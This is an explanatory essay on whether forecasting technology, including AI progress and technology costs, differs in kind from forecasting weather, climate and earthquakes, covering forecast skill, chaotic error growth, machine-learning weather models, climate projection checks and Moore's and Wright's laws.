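# Is forecasting technology different in kind from forecasting physical systems, and what can each teach the other?

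## The claim that technology is different, and what it could mean

Meteorologists forecast rain and storms. Engineers, investors and governments forecast what a solar panel will cost in ten years, how many households will own an electric car, or when a machine will be able to translate a novel. Some people who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) think they have little to learn from meteorologists, because they believe technology, especially computing, differs in kind from physical systems.

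Vipul Naik briefly stated this claim, which he doubted, in 2014 while studying forecasting for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that works on the risks of advanced AI. He wrote a series of posts on weather, climate, the economy, politics, population, energy and technology, and ended it with advice to forecasters. His impression was that AI forecasting took little from other fields. He had seen no clear justification for this, only the usual arguments that Moore's law (the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years) had proved robust and that the world of technology differs fundamentally from the world of physical things. He asked that at least some future work look at problems outside computing and explain which lessons carry over, which don't, and why.

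Naik called this a rough impression and named nobody who held the view, so it is weak evidence of how common the view was. But the arguments for it are easy to find in print. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made an argument like the one from Moore's law about the scaling laws of AI, which relate a model's capabilities to the computing power behind it. He wrote that these laws now have over a decade of evidence.

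A long unbroken trend shows that one quantity was forecastable while the trend lasted. It does not show that experience from other fields is irrelevant, and it may be weak evidence about technologies in general. An American Affairs essay that draws on the energy scholar Vaclav Smil treats Moore's law as an exception among technologies, and one near its end. Commenting on Amodei's phrase "smooth, unyielding increase", Glenn Lockwood writes that people are reinterpreting scaling laws as they earlier reinterpreted Moore's law to keep it alive. If people switch to a new measure whenever the old one falters, the law cannot fail, and its unbroken record is no longer evidence of much.

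### Three readings of the claim

"Technology is different" can mean that technology is more predictable than physical systems, that it is less predictable, or that forecasting it requires different methods. People switch between these meanings, although the first two contradict each other.

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil holds that technology is highly predictable. In *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology*, a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Kurzweil (2005) granted that he could not predict Google's share price in three years or which wireless standard would win. But he said he could give a figure for the cost of computing in 2010, or of sequencing a base pair of DNA in 2012, and that it would probably be accurate. He compared technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour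 of the whole gas very precisely. In the same way, he argued, many unpredictable projects add up to a predictable total.

The analogy depends on the errors cancelling out. In a gas they do, because there are trillions of molecules and no common influence pushes them all off course together. Technology projects are far fewer, and they share suppliers, investors and ideas, so a shortage or a recession can affect most of them at once. Kurzweil answers that his curves stayed smooth through wars and recessions, but that is an empirical claim about the series he chose and doesn't follow from thermodynamics. Naik heard the claim that technology is different used as a reason to ignore how people forecast physical systems. Kurzweil's argument gives little reason to do so, because he thinks technology is predictable in the way a physical system is.

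Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) might be more predictable in principle than a sports match. A match involves chance that no amount of knowledge removes, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. The arrival of such AI might involve almost none, since someone who understood AI and economics well enough could know nearly everything relevant. This suggestion is about an ideal forecaster and doesn't imply that actual forecasters can predict the arrival well.

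The best-known argument for the opposite view, that technology is the less predictable of the two, comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. An essay on energy forecasts in the magazine City Journal makes a similar argument. It lists railways, cars, electricity, the telephone and the Internet as transformations that no one predicted, and concludes, with a phrase from Bill Gates, that discovery has no "predictor function". But the essay also reports considerable regularity after the discovery. Cars took about 20 years to go from invention to a practical design and nearly 20 more to reach mass sales, and computers and the Internet moved at a similar pace. These cases are hand-picked, but they suggest that invention is less predictable than what follows it.

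That essay also offers a physical reason for treating computing as special. Information hardware now uses over 100 million times less energy per logical operation than it did at the dawn of modern computing. A car engine that had improved similarly would be the size of an ant and a thousand times more powerful. Real ant-sized engines deliver 100 billion times less power than a car, because gravity, friction and thermodynamics limit the work of moving heavy things. The point about engines is sound, but it distinguishes chips from engines, which are both technologies.

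It also doesn't determine how costs change. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compared three ways of producing electricity. The price of coal, after inflation, had shown no long-run trend in 150 years. Nuclear electricity had become two or three times more expensive. The price of solar modules had fallen from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 (in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013. Solar power is an energy technology, as coal power is, and its price fell without the extreme miniaturization that an ant-sized engine would require.

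Vipul Naik is a source for the third meaning, that technology needs different methods. In *Claim* (2014), a post on how to think about AI progress, he preferred scenario analysis to quantitative forecasting. A quantitative forecaster names an outcome, a date or a probability that others can score later. A scenario analyst describes several detailed futures, separates what they share from what is uncertain, and looks for early signs of which one is coming true. Naik preferred scenarios mainly because the uncertainty was so wide, since a forecast of AI must combine doubts about hardware with doubts about software. He quoted a 2009 conversation in which Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI expected self-improving AI within one to ten decades and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought a few thousand years more reasonable.

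Scenarios also have drawbacks. Naik proposed working in stages of 10 to 15 years, with new scenarios branching from each earlier one, so three scenarios per stage become 27 after three stages. One reader, jbash, asked why anyone should have to choose between the two methods. Naik supported his preference for scenarios with examples from other fields, including reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and observed that scenario analysis becomes more common in many disciplines as forecasts look further ahead. Climate is a physical system, so if climate scientists and AI forecasters both use scenarios, the long time horizon and the uncertainty explain the choice better than anything special about technology.

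### Neither side is a single class

Physical systems differ greatly in how predictable they are. Astronomers can compute the dates of eclipses centuries ahead. Weather forecasts lose their value after about two weeks, and according to *Why Can't We Predict the Weather More Than 2 Weeks in Advance?* (Lutsko, 2019), even a perfect model would not lift that limit, because tiny errors in the observed state of the atmosphere grow. Climate scientists can project average temperatures decades ahead for a given path of greenhouse gas emissions, though not the weather on any particular day. Seismologists can estimate how often a region has large earthquakes but cannot give the date of the next one.

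Weather and climate forecasts even concern the same atmosphere. Columbia Engineering explains that the atmosphere's "memory" lasts only a few days, so longer-range forecasts must include slower-changing factors such as snow cover and the surface temperature of the Pacific. Predictability therefore depends on the question as well as the system, and we can't say whether technology is more predictable than the weather without specifying which quantity is being forecast and how far ahead.

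Technology divides in a similar way, into at least four targets.

| Target | A typical question | What makes it a separate problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | What will a watt of solar capacity cost in 2035? | Long numerical records often exist |
| Capability | Which tasks will an AI model be able to do next year? | The forecaster must first choose a test |
| Adoption | When will a quarter of households own one? | Buyers, employers and laws affect the pace |
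| Date of invention | When will the first such machine exist? | It happens once, so there is no earlier series of the same event |

Accuracy in forecasting one thing is poor evidence of accuracy in forecasting another. Fortune (2026) judged that Amodei had been largely accurate about when certain AI capabilities would arrive but less accurate about their impacts. Amodei himself forecasts capability and adoption separately. He expected AI as capable as all humans within two years, but thought it would take longer to spread through society. Adoption times also vary widely between technologies. According to Kurzweil (2006), the telephone took half a century to reach a quarter of the US population, and the Web took seven years.

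Dates of invention cause the most trouble because people tend to derive them from one of the other targets. In a discussion of when AI will be created, MIRI gives the example of the writer Vernor Vinge, who based his 1993 predictions about AI on hardware trends. In a 2003 reprint, Vinge added that sufficient hardware might arrive before the software problem was solved. Even an exact forecast of computing costs may therefore not tell us when AI will be invented.

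### The terms of comparison

Comparing forecasts across fields takes a few technical terms, all of which have everyday counterparts.

The **forecast horizon** is how far into the future a forecast reaches. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs a forecast with a horizon of hours, and a couple choosing a month for their wedding needs one with a horizon of perhaps a year.

A **baseline forecast** is a simple rule that any serious method must beat. A commuter can guess that tomorrow's journey will take as long as today's, which forecasters call persistence, or as long as the average journey, which they call climatology even outside weather forecasting. Such rules are harder to beat than they look. In weather forecasting, beating both took more arithmetic than people could do by hand before the weather arrived, according to Naik's *Lessons from weather forecasting and its history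 for forecasting as a domain* (2014).

**Skill** measures how far a method improves on the baseline:

skill = 1 − (error of the method ÷ error of the baseline)

If the commuter's phone is wrong by 5 minutes on average and persistence is wrong by 10, the phone's skill is 0.5. A perfect method scores 1, a method only as good as the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

The score depends heavily on the baseline, which needs to be chosen carefully for technology. Naik's *Paradigm shifts in forecasting* (2014) distinguishes persistence of levels (tomorrow equals today) from persistence of trends (tomorrow's change equals today's). Suppose a device costs $100 and has been getting 10% cheaper each year. An expert predicts that it will cost $62 in five years, and the price turns out to be $55. A forecast of no change misses by $45 and the expert's misses by $7, so the expert's skill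 is 0.84. Continuing the old trend gives $59, which misses by only $4. Against that baseline, the expert's skill is −0.75, meaning the expert's forecast was less accurate than the baseline.

A **hindcast** is a forecast for a past date that uses only data from before that date. For example, a café owner might predict last December's sales from the figures up to November, then compare the prediction with what she actually sold. Farmer and Lafond relied on hindcasts because they could run many tests without waiting for future data. However, the person who builds the model usually knows what happened and may unintentionally tune the model to match.

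**Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. A friend who says "80% sure I'll be on time" on ten occasions, and is on time for eight of them, is well calibrated. Calibration doesn't guarantee skill. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated but will tell people nothing beyond that frequency.

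A **conditional projection** states what will happen if something else does, such as "if we keep to this speed, we'll arrive at noon". Stopping for lunch doesn't prove that projection wrong, because its condition no longer holds. Climate projections have this form, with emissions as the condition. So do the scaling laws of AI, which give capability for a certain amount of computing power but not how much of it companies will buy. Anyone who turns a scaling law into a dated forecast must also forecast investment, and any error in the investment forecast will affect the dated one.

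### Difference in degree and difference in kind

With these terms, we can state the claim so that evidence could count against it. A field's error law is the curve showing how the typical size of its forecast errors changes with the forecast horizon, together with the spread of errors around that curve.

Two fields differ in degree if they follow the same error law with other parameters. Write E(τ) for the typical error at horizon τ. Fields A and B differ only in degree if there are two fixed numbers, *a* and *b*, such that at every horizon

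E_B(τ) = *b* × E_A(τ ÷ *a*)

Here *a* stretches the time axis, so that days in one field may correspond to years in the other, and *b* stretches the error axis. The spread of errors must also match after this rescaling. The fields differ in kind if no such rescaling maps one law onto the other. For example, no rescaling can turn an error that levels off into one that grows without limit.

Farmer and Lafond provide an example of a difference in degree among technologies. They assumed that the logarithm of every technology's cost follows the same random process, a steady average change plus random shocks, and that only the average change and the size of the shocks vary. Transistors and American milk are near opposite extremes, with yearly cost shocks about twelve times as large for transistors. After they rescaled the hindcast errors for volatility and horizon, the errors for 53 technologies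 roughly followed one distribution. So a very large gap in predictability can still be a difference in degree. However, they tested this only on technologies with a statistically significant improvement in cost, dropping 13 of their original 66, including nuclear electricity. They also did not compare technologies with physical systems.

A test of this sort can mislead if it covers too few forecast horizons, since almost any two rising curves look alike over a short stretch. The result also depends on what is being forecast. For example, solar prices might pass the test when compared with temperatures, even if invention dates would fail it.

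Whether technology differs from physical systems in degree or in kind determines what forecasters in one field can borrow from the other. If the difference is one of degree, they can take the other field's error formula and estimate new parameters for it. If it is one of kind, the formula is useless, but hindcasts, baselines and calibration checks still work because they don't depend on how errors grow. AI forecasters should therefore score their forecasts as meteorologists do in either case.

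## How weather, climate and earthquakes are forecast, and where the forecasts fail

To judge whether technology follows a different error law from physical systems, we need to know the physical ones, and weather's is the best measured. Forecasters publish predictions every day and check them against what happened, which Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, count as a fundamental advantage over many other sciences. Climate scientists and seismologists have far fewer outcomes to check, and their forecasts fail for different reasons.

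### From observations to a forecast

Numerical weather prediction uses the laws of physics to calculate future weather from present weather. The American meteorologist Cleveland Abbe and the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed it at the start of the twentieth century, when there were no computers and few regular observations. In Bjerknes's scheme, the forecaster first establishes the current state of the atmosphere from observations, then calculates how it will change.

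The calculation uses a small set of equations. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's laws of motion to the air on a rotating planet. Another equation accounts for the air's mass, the first law of thermodynamics accounts for its heat, and the ideal gas law relates its pressure to its density and temperature. Nobody can solve these equations exactly, so modellers divide the atmosphere into boxes and time into short steps. At each step, a computer uses the conditions in each box and its neighbours to calculate the change in that box, adds the change to the current values and repeats the process. By 2015, according to Bauer and colleagues, forecasting centres were doing this at about half a billion points per step.

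A thundercloud can be smaller than one of the model's grid boxes, so the equations can't represent it directly. Modellers add a formula, called a parameterization, that estimates the average effect of such clouds on the box. Smaller boxes reduce the need for these formulas but require more computation. Halving the grid spacing in all three dimensions and halving the time step multiplies the computation by 2⁴, or 16.

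Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician, tried the method by hand. In 1922 he published an attempted six-hour forecast that had taken him six weeks to calculate. He calculated a pressure rise of 145 millibars, more than the difference between a strong high and a deep storm, when the real pressure had hardly changed. According to *Lessons from weather forecasting and its history for forecasting as a domain*, he could have made a decent forecast by hand if he had applied a standard adjustment to his starting data. Few of his contemporaries had reason to believe that the method was better than his result suggested.

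In 1950 a team led by the meteorologist Jule Charney ran a simplified version of the calculation on ENIAC, an early electronic computer. The team produced hindcasts, which are forecasts of weather that has already happened. The machine needed 24 hours to calculate 24 hours of weather, which was too slow to predict it in advance. Meteorologists in Stockholm made the first real-time computer forecasts in 1954, and only the supercomputers of the 1970s could handle the full equations.

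Modern centres put great effort into the starting state, which was Richardson's weak point. Observations are too sparse to fill the whole grid, so forecasters begin with a first guess, taken from their previous forecast, and correct it with measurements from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations. This is called data assimilation. Suppose the first guess for a town is 10°C, with a typical error of 2°C, and a thermometer there reads 13°C, with a typical error of 1°C. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate weights each value by one over the square of its error:

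(10 × 0.25 + 13 × 1) ÷ 1.25 = 12.4°C

The typical error of this estimate is about 0.9°C, smaller than the error of either source. Forecasting centres solve a much larger version of this problem for the whole globe, using observations spread over several hours. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) adopted the method in 1997.

Gaps in observations can spoil forecasts thousands of kilometres away. Bauer and colleagues describe a six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014 that put a large atmospheric wave in the wrong place. The error appeared to come from the tropical East Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. When researchers reran the forecast and kept that region close to its observed state, the error over Europe fell by about half.

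### How small errors become large ones

Even the best starting state contains errors, and they grow. In the 1960s Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed that two almost identical states of a system like the atmosphere move apart roughly exponentially. The difference between them stops growing when they are no more alike than the weather on two randomly chosen days from the same season. By then the forecast is no better than the long-run average.

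Let *E*₀ be the starting error, *E*ₘₐₓ the error at which the forecast becomes useless, and *D* the time in which errors double. The usable range *T* is then

*T* = *D* × log₂(*E*ₘₐₓ ÷ *E*₀)

Suppose forecast errors double every two days and start at one eighth of their maximum. They reach a quarter of the maximum after two days, half after four and the full maximum after six, so the forecast is usable for about six days. If a new satellite network halves the starting error, that adds only two usable days. Gaining another two days requires halving the starting error again.

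Lorenz's 1969 work suggested that more accurate measurements could not extend the range of forecasts indefinitely, as this rule would allow. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, explain that he used a simplified model of turbulence in which errors at small scales spread to larger ones so quickly that even the largest became unpredictable after about two weeks. They reserve the term "butterfly effect" for this stronger result rather than for ordinary sensitivity to the starting state.

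The table illustrates the difference with invented numbers. In the middle column, errors always take two days to double. In the right-hand column, errors smaller than one eighth double faster, taking one day to grow from a sixteenth to an eighth, half a day from a thirty-second to a sixteenth, and so on.

| Starting error, as a share of the maximum | Usable days with a constant doubling time | Usable days if smaller errors grow faster |
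|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 6 | 6 |
| 1/16 | 8 | 7 |
| 1/32 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1/64 | 12 | 7.75 |
| Approaching zero | No limit | 8 |

In the real atmosphere, small differences first grow fastest in storm clouds. Simulations suggest that a tiny disturbance can completely rearrange the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. The differences then spread outwards in waves, alter ordinary weather systems and eventually reach the largest atmospheric patterns on the planet.

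Today's forecasts don't reach this limit because their starting errors are large enough to affect whole weather systems from the start. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that these errors would have to fall to about 10% of their current size before rapid error growth from small scales became the main problem. Better observations can therefore still extend forecasts at the ordinary rate.

The two-week limit is also approximate. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the global atmosphere. Later simulations gave somewhat longer limits, including about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

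How far ahead forecasters can predict also depends on what they want to know. Bauer and colleagues put the limit at hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for accurate warnings of high-impact weather, about a month for large weather patterns and about a season for anomalies in the global circulation. For longer horizons, forecasters have to predict averages over larger areas and longer periods.

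Forecasts have improved steadily within these limits. Bauer and colleagues report that forecasts for three to ten days ahead gained about one day of useful range per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. According to The Irish Times' *Talking about the weather*, one-week forecasts are now about as good as three-day forecasts were in 1980. If errors double every two days and the model is perfect, gaining a day requires cutting the starting error by about 29%. This figure only illustrates how hard it is to gain a day, because forecasters improved their models as well as their starting states.

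The error in a weather forecast therefore grows quickly and then levels off, unlike the error in forecasting a random walk, which keeps growing. Weather error levels off because the atmosphere stays within a familiar range, which limits how wrong even a useless forecast for next month can be.

### How ensembles measure the uncertainty

A single forecast doesn't show how much to trust it, so forecasters run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. The differences are about as large as the likely errors in the starting state. Forecasters also vary how the model represents physical processes, because the model is imperfect too. If it rains in a town in 35 of 50 runs, the raw forecast is a 70% chance of rain. Forecasters can check whether such figures are well calibrated by comparing them with how often it rained after past forecasts of 70%.

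The runs in an ensemble stay close together for a week when started on some days, but separate after two days when started on others. Users can therefore use the spread to judge when a particular forecast is unreliable, which they can't do with a long-run average error.

Averaging the runs also reduces the error at long range. If the temperature has variance σ² around its seasonal average, a forecaster who always predicts that average has a mean squared error of σ². A single run that has lost all connection with the real weather is in effect another random day from the same season, so its mean squared error is 2σ² and its skill against climatology is 1 − 2σ²/σ² = −1. The average of many such runs approaches the seasonal average, so its skill approaches 0. While the runs still track the real weather to some extent, averaging keeps the features on which they agree and smooths out the rest.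 Vonich and Hakim cite work in which ensembles had some skill up to about 23 days ahead.

However, an ensemble covers only the uncertainties that its designers included. If every run uses the same faulty formula for clouds, they can all agree and be wrong. For this reason, meteorologists often combine different models when forecasting a week or more ahead, although models from different centres may still share assumptions.

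### Forecasts without the equations of motion

Since about 2022, machine-learning models have rivalled the physical ones. These are neural networks that contain no explicit equations of motion. To train one, developers give it the state of the atmosphere at one time, compare its output with the state some hours later, and adjust its parameters to reduce the error. They repeat this over decades of records. To make a longer forecast, they feed each output back in as the next starting state.

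Google DeepMind's GraphCast model produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute. Its developers' paper, *GraphCast* (2022), reports that the model was significantly more accurate than the best operational single-run system on 90% of 1,380 targets. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems on five-day forecasts of a standard measure of air pressure patterns. Restated as skill against climatology, its figures are about 0.90 for GenCast, another machine-learning model, and 0.86 for ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast.

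This success overturned an old argument against forecasting the weather from data alone. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) recall an estimate that doing so would require about 10³⁰ years of records, whereas current models use about 40. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the archive for a day almost identical to today and predict whatever followed it. Neural networks instead learn a general rule for how the weather changes from one state to the next, and can apply what they learn from one region to similar events elsewhere. People had read the estimate as a limit on all data-based methods, but it described how much data one method would need.

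The new AI models still depend on physical modelling. Developers train them on reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather made by combining old observations with a physical model. Most also need a starting state produced in the same way. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, therefore conclude that AI shifts the need for physical modelling rather than removing it. They also report that AI models can do worse than physical ones on record-breaking extremes, which are absent from the training data.

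AI weather models show other weaknesses in long runs. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine of them for a simulated year. Some runs became unstable, some drifted away from realistic conditions, and some lost the cycle of the seasons. A model can evidently be accurate for ten days without reproducing the slow processes that keep the real atmosphere within its usual range.

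### A disputed test of the two-week limit

Because these models are fast, Vonich and Hakim could test whether a better starting state could produce an accurate forecast well beyond two weeks. They ran GraphCast forward from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. For each one, they measured how far the forecast was from what happened, calculated which changes to the starting state would reduce the error, made those changes and ran the forecast again. They began with the first two days of each forecast and gradually extended the period.

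After this tuning, the average error at ten days was 86% lower than in the original forecasts, and the least successful case improved by 77%. In a subset of 61 cases tuned over 32 days with more precise arithmetic, the forecasts stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and kept statistically detectable skill for 33 days.

No forecaster could have done this at the time, because the tuning used the weather the forecasts were supposed to predict. Vonich and Hakim present the result as proof that such starting states exist and leave open whether anyone could find them in advance.

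Some evidence suggests that the tuned states contain real information. Each starting state consisted of two snapshots and had to reproduce up to 128 later ones, so the researchers could adjust far fewer numbers than they were trying to match. The corrections were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere. On average, they also strengthened the tropical circulation, which other researchers had found to be too weak in the same reanalysis.

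But a tuned starting state can also compensate for faults in GraphCast. If the model always moves storms too slowly, for example, placing them too far ahead at the start will improve the forecast but make the starting state less accurate. When Vonich and Hakim gave the tuned states to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by 21% at four days, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Part of this gap may be because Pangu-Weather could accept only one of the two snapshots.

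In their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and made small adjustments to GraphCast itself. This improved the forecasts about as much as changing the starting state had, so a better fit doesn't show whether the original error came from the starting state or the model. They then accepted changes to the starting state only if Pangu-Weather's forecast also improved, and the gap between the two models' average error reductions narrowed from 64% to 10%. This makes it more plausible that the remaining changes correct real errors in the estimated state of the atmosphere, though the procedure still requires knowing how the weather turned out.

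GraphCast may not even contain the process that is supposed to cause the limit. Selz and Craig started several AI models from states that differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty, and compared them with a physical model detailed enough to represent storm clouds. In the physical model, the differences grew very quickly at first. No AI model reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Some showed no rapid growth, while others showed growth that came from numerical noise and in some cases disappeared on a different type of processor.

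*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four newer models designed to produce ensembles. In all four, differences spread from small scales to larger ones, as they should, but the models poorly reproduced the rapid early growth at small scales. Both teams started their forecasts from 26 June 2021, so their results are not fully independent evidence.

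Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the missing error growth and the good forecasts have the same cause. Training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions, so the models learn the average effect of those motions without the errors they bring. In one experiment, they compared versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time stayed skilful for 9.3 days, and its errors grew slowly. Errors in the one-hour version grew much more like those in a physical model, but it stayed skilful for only 2 days.

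A one-hour model also has to process its own output 24 times as often, which could add errors. The team's experiments with a simplified atmosphere suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, because shorter steps alone did not produce the rapid growth. It appeared when the training data also included the small-scale variables.

Vonich and Hakim interpret the missing growth differently. They suggest that small-scale errors may have little influence on large weather patterns, in which case models can safely leave them out and the true limit lies beyond 30 days. Their forecasts matched the real atmosphere for several weeks, which supports this view. But GraphCast lacks the disputed error growth, and its starting states were fitted using the weather being forecast, so the test cannot show that this growth is harmless. A limit of around two weeks remains the safer assumption for daily weather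 forecasts made without knowledge of the outcome.

### Why climate averages are easier to project

Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on 14 July 2050, but we can be confident that July 2050 will be warmer there than January 2050. The difference between the months depends on how much sunlight reaches Paris, and hardly at all on the exact state of today's air. A small error in a forecast's starting data can move a predicted storm from Tuesday to Thursday without changing the thirty-year average.

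Climate scientists project such averages. Beucler and colleagues stress that this is a different task from extending a weather forecast, because the aim is to estimate how weather statistics will respond to changes in influences from outside the atmosphere, called forcings, such as greenhouse gas emissions or land use.

A simple formula shows why chaos matters less here. If carbon dioxide rises from a concentration *C*₀ to *C* and stays there, the eventual warming is approximately

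Δ*T* = *S* × log₂(*C* ÷ *C*₀)

where *S* is the warming from each doubling of carbon dioxide. With *S* at 3°C, a central estimate, a rise from the pre-industrial level of 280 parts per million to 420 gives about 1.8°C. If *S* is really 2.5°C the answer is 1.5°C, and if it is 4°C the answer is 2.3°C. An error in *S* changes the result in proportion and does not double every few days. The formula leaves out other gases, the cooling effect of airborne particles and the slow warming of the oceans, all of which full climate models include.

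The other large uncertainty is *C*, which depends on how much fossil fuel people burn. A climate projection assumes a path for emissions, so it can miss either because the model was wrong or because emissions followed a different path.

Zeke Hausfather and colleagues separated these two sources of error in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020). They compared projections of global average temperature published since 1970 with the warming that followed, and most were consistent with it. When they accounted for the difference between the forcings that modellers had assumed and those that occurred, even more of the projections agreed with observations.

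Suppose a model projected 0.25°C of warming per decade on the assumption that forcing would grow 25% faster than it did. If the observed warming was 0.20°C per decade, the projection was 25% too high, but the model's relationship between forcing and temperature was about right. Correcting the projection for the actual forcing shows how good the model was, but the forecast has to be judged without that correction, because someone planning sea defences would have received the wrong figure.

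These comparisons are stronger evidence than most hindcasts, because the early modellers published before the warming happened. However, global average temperature is one of the easiest climate variables to project, since local fluctuations largely cancel out. Projecting it accurately doesn't guarantee a good projection of rainfall in a particular country.

Colfescu and colleagues found a similar contrast when they checked how well 159 climate models, from five generations since 1995, reproduced the observed climate. Errors in surface air temperature fell by a factor of 2.7 between the first generation and the latest, but errors in precipitation fell by only 7%. Their overall index of error declined by about 13.5% with each doubling of estimated computing power, though better science contributed to that decline too. At that rate, halving the remaining error would take about 28 times as much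 computing. The index measures how well models match the climate of recent decades, so it is only indirect evidence of how accurate their projections are.

Unlike most daily weather forecasts, climate projections may also have to cover conditions that nobody has observed, such as the modern Earth with twice its pre-industrial carbon dioxide. Beucler and colleagues consider it infeasible to learn the climate's response to such conditions from observations alone. They propose that an AI climate model should at least let scientists vary each forcing independently, and that developers should test it on conditions outside its training data. A model that has only learned how temperature and carbon dioxide rose together may fail when one changes without the other.

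### Earthquake rates and earthquake dates

Seismologists know much less than meteorologists about the starting state of their system. The stresses that cause an earthquake build up kilometres underground, where instruments can rarely measure them directly. Seismologists therefore can't simulate a fault from its present state, as meteorologists do with the atmosphere, and rely mainly on statistics of past earthquakes.

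The most important regularity is the Gutenberg–Richter law, named after the seismologists Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter:

log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *bM*

Here *N* is the number of earthquakes per year in a region with magnitude *M* or greater. The constant *a* reflects how active the region is, and *b* gives the proportion of small earthquakes to large ones. In most regions *b* is close to 1, so earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude.

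Take a region where *a* is 5 and *b* is 1. It will have about ten earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, one a year of magnitude 5 or more, one per decade of magnitude 6 or more, and one per century of magnitude 7 or more. If the large earthquakes occur independently of one another, the chance of at least one of magnitude 7 or more in the next 30 years is

1 − e^(−30 ÷ 100) ≈ 26%

An engineer can use this figure to decide how strong a bridge should be, but not to predict when an earthquake will happen. Assuming independence, the chance for the next 30 years stays at 26% no matter how long the region has been quiet.

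Seismologists can also use the law to estimate the rate of large earthquakes from the many small ones, but the estimate is sensitive to *b*. If the region still has ten earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more but *b* is 0.9, earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more occur about once every 50 years, twice as often as before. A small error in *b* can therefore double the estimated rate, and the historical record may be too short to reveal the mistake.

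The best-known attempt to predict an earthquake's date from past rates took place at Parkfield, a village on California's San Andreas Fault. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The average interval was about 22 years, which put the next one in about 1988. In 1985 the seismologists William Bakun and Allan Lindh published a forecast centred on that year, with a 95% chance that the earthquake would strike before 1993. Scientists installed a dense network of instruments to record it and any warning signs.

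The earthquake struck on 28 September 2004, on the expected stretch of fault and with about the expected magnitude, but some 16 years after the forecast's central date. The instruments recorded no clear warning that scientists could have used to predict it a few days ahead.

The forecast depended on only five intervals, which ranged from 12 to 32 years and had a standard deviation of about 7 years. The earthquakes were less regular than they appeared, since the 1934 one came early and the 1966 one late. With so few cases, the forecasters could not reliably estimate how much the intervals varied, and their 95% window was too narrow. Anyone who infers a cycle from a handful of events risks the same error.

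Machine learning has so far helped seismologists more with detecting earthquakes than with predicting them. *Deep-learning seismology* (2022), a review by Mostafa Mousavi and Gregory Beroza, describes how neural networks can find earthquake signals in noisy recordings. More complete records of small earthquakes help scientists map faults and estimate the constants in the Gutenberg–Richter law, but they have not yet led to a reliable way of predicting when large earthquakes will happen.

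In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues reported that a neural network with 13,451 parameters forecast the locations of aftershocks better than a standard method based on changes in stress. The network did not forecast when the aftershocks would occur. A year later, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched its accuracy with a two-parameter statistical model.

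## How technology trends are forecast and how their errors grow

Meteorologists can calculate tomorrow's weather from the laws of physics. Nobody has comparable equations for the price of a solar panel, so people who forecast technology costs usually ask experts or extend past trends. Trend methods are easier to test, because a researcher can apply one rule to dozens of old price series and measure the forecast errors.

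Much of this testing comes from one group of researchers, first at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico and later at the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) in Oxford. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of the Oxford work. INET Oxford has announced a further programme on the energy transition and on the spread and performance of AI. The group's main cost studies share authors and draw mostly on one database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

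### Moore's law and Wright's law

In its general form, Moore's law holds that a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year:

*p*(*t*) = *p*₀ × e^(*μt*)

Here *p*₀ is the starting cost, *t* is the number of years and *μ* is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the cost. A *μ* of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 9.5% a year.

Wright's law is older. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, reported that the cost of building aeroplanes fell as manufacturers built more of them. The law that bears his name relates cost to cumulative production *Z*, the total number of units ever made:

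*p* = *c* × *Z*^*ω*

The constant *c* sets the scale, and *ω* is negative. Each doubling of *Z* multiplies the cost by 2^*ω*, so an *ω* of −0.32 means the cost falls by 20% per doubling.

Wright's law and Moore's law suggest different causes for falling costs. People often attribute Wright's law to learning by doing, in which workers and engineers find better methods as they make more units. Under Moore's law, costs fall over time regardless of how much is produced.

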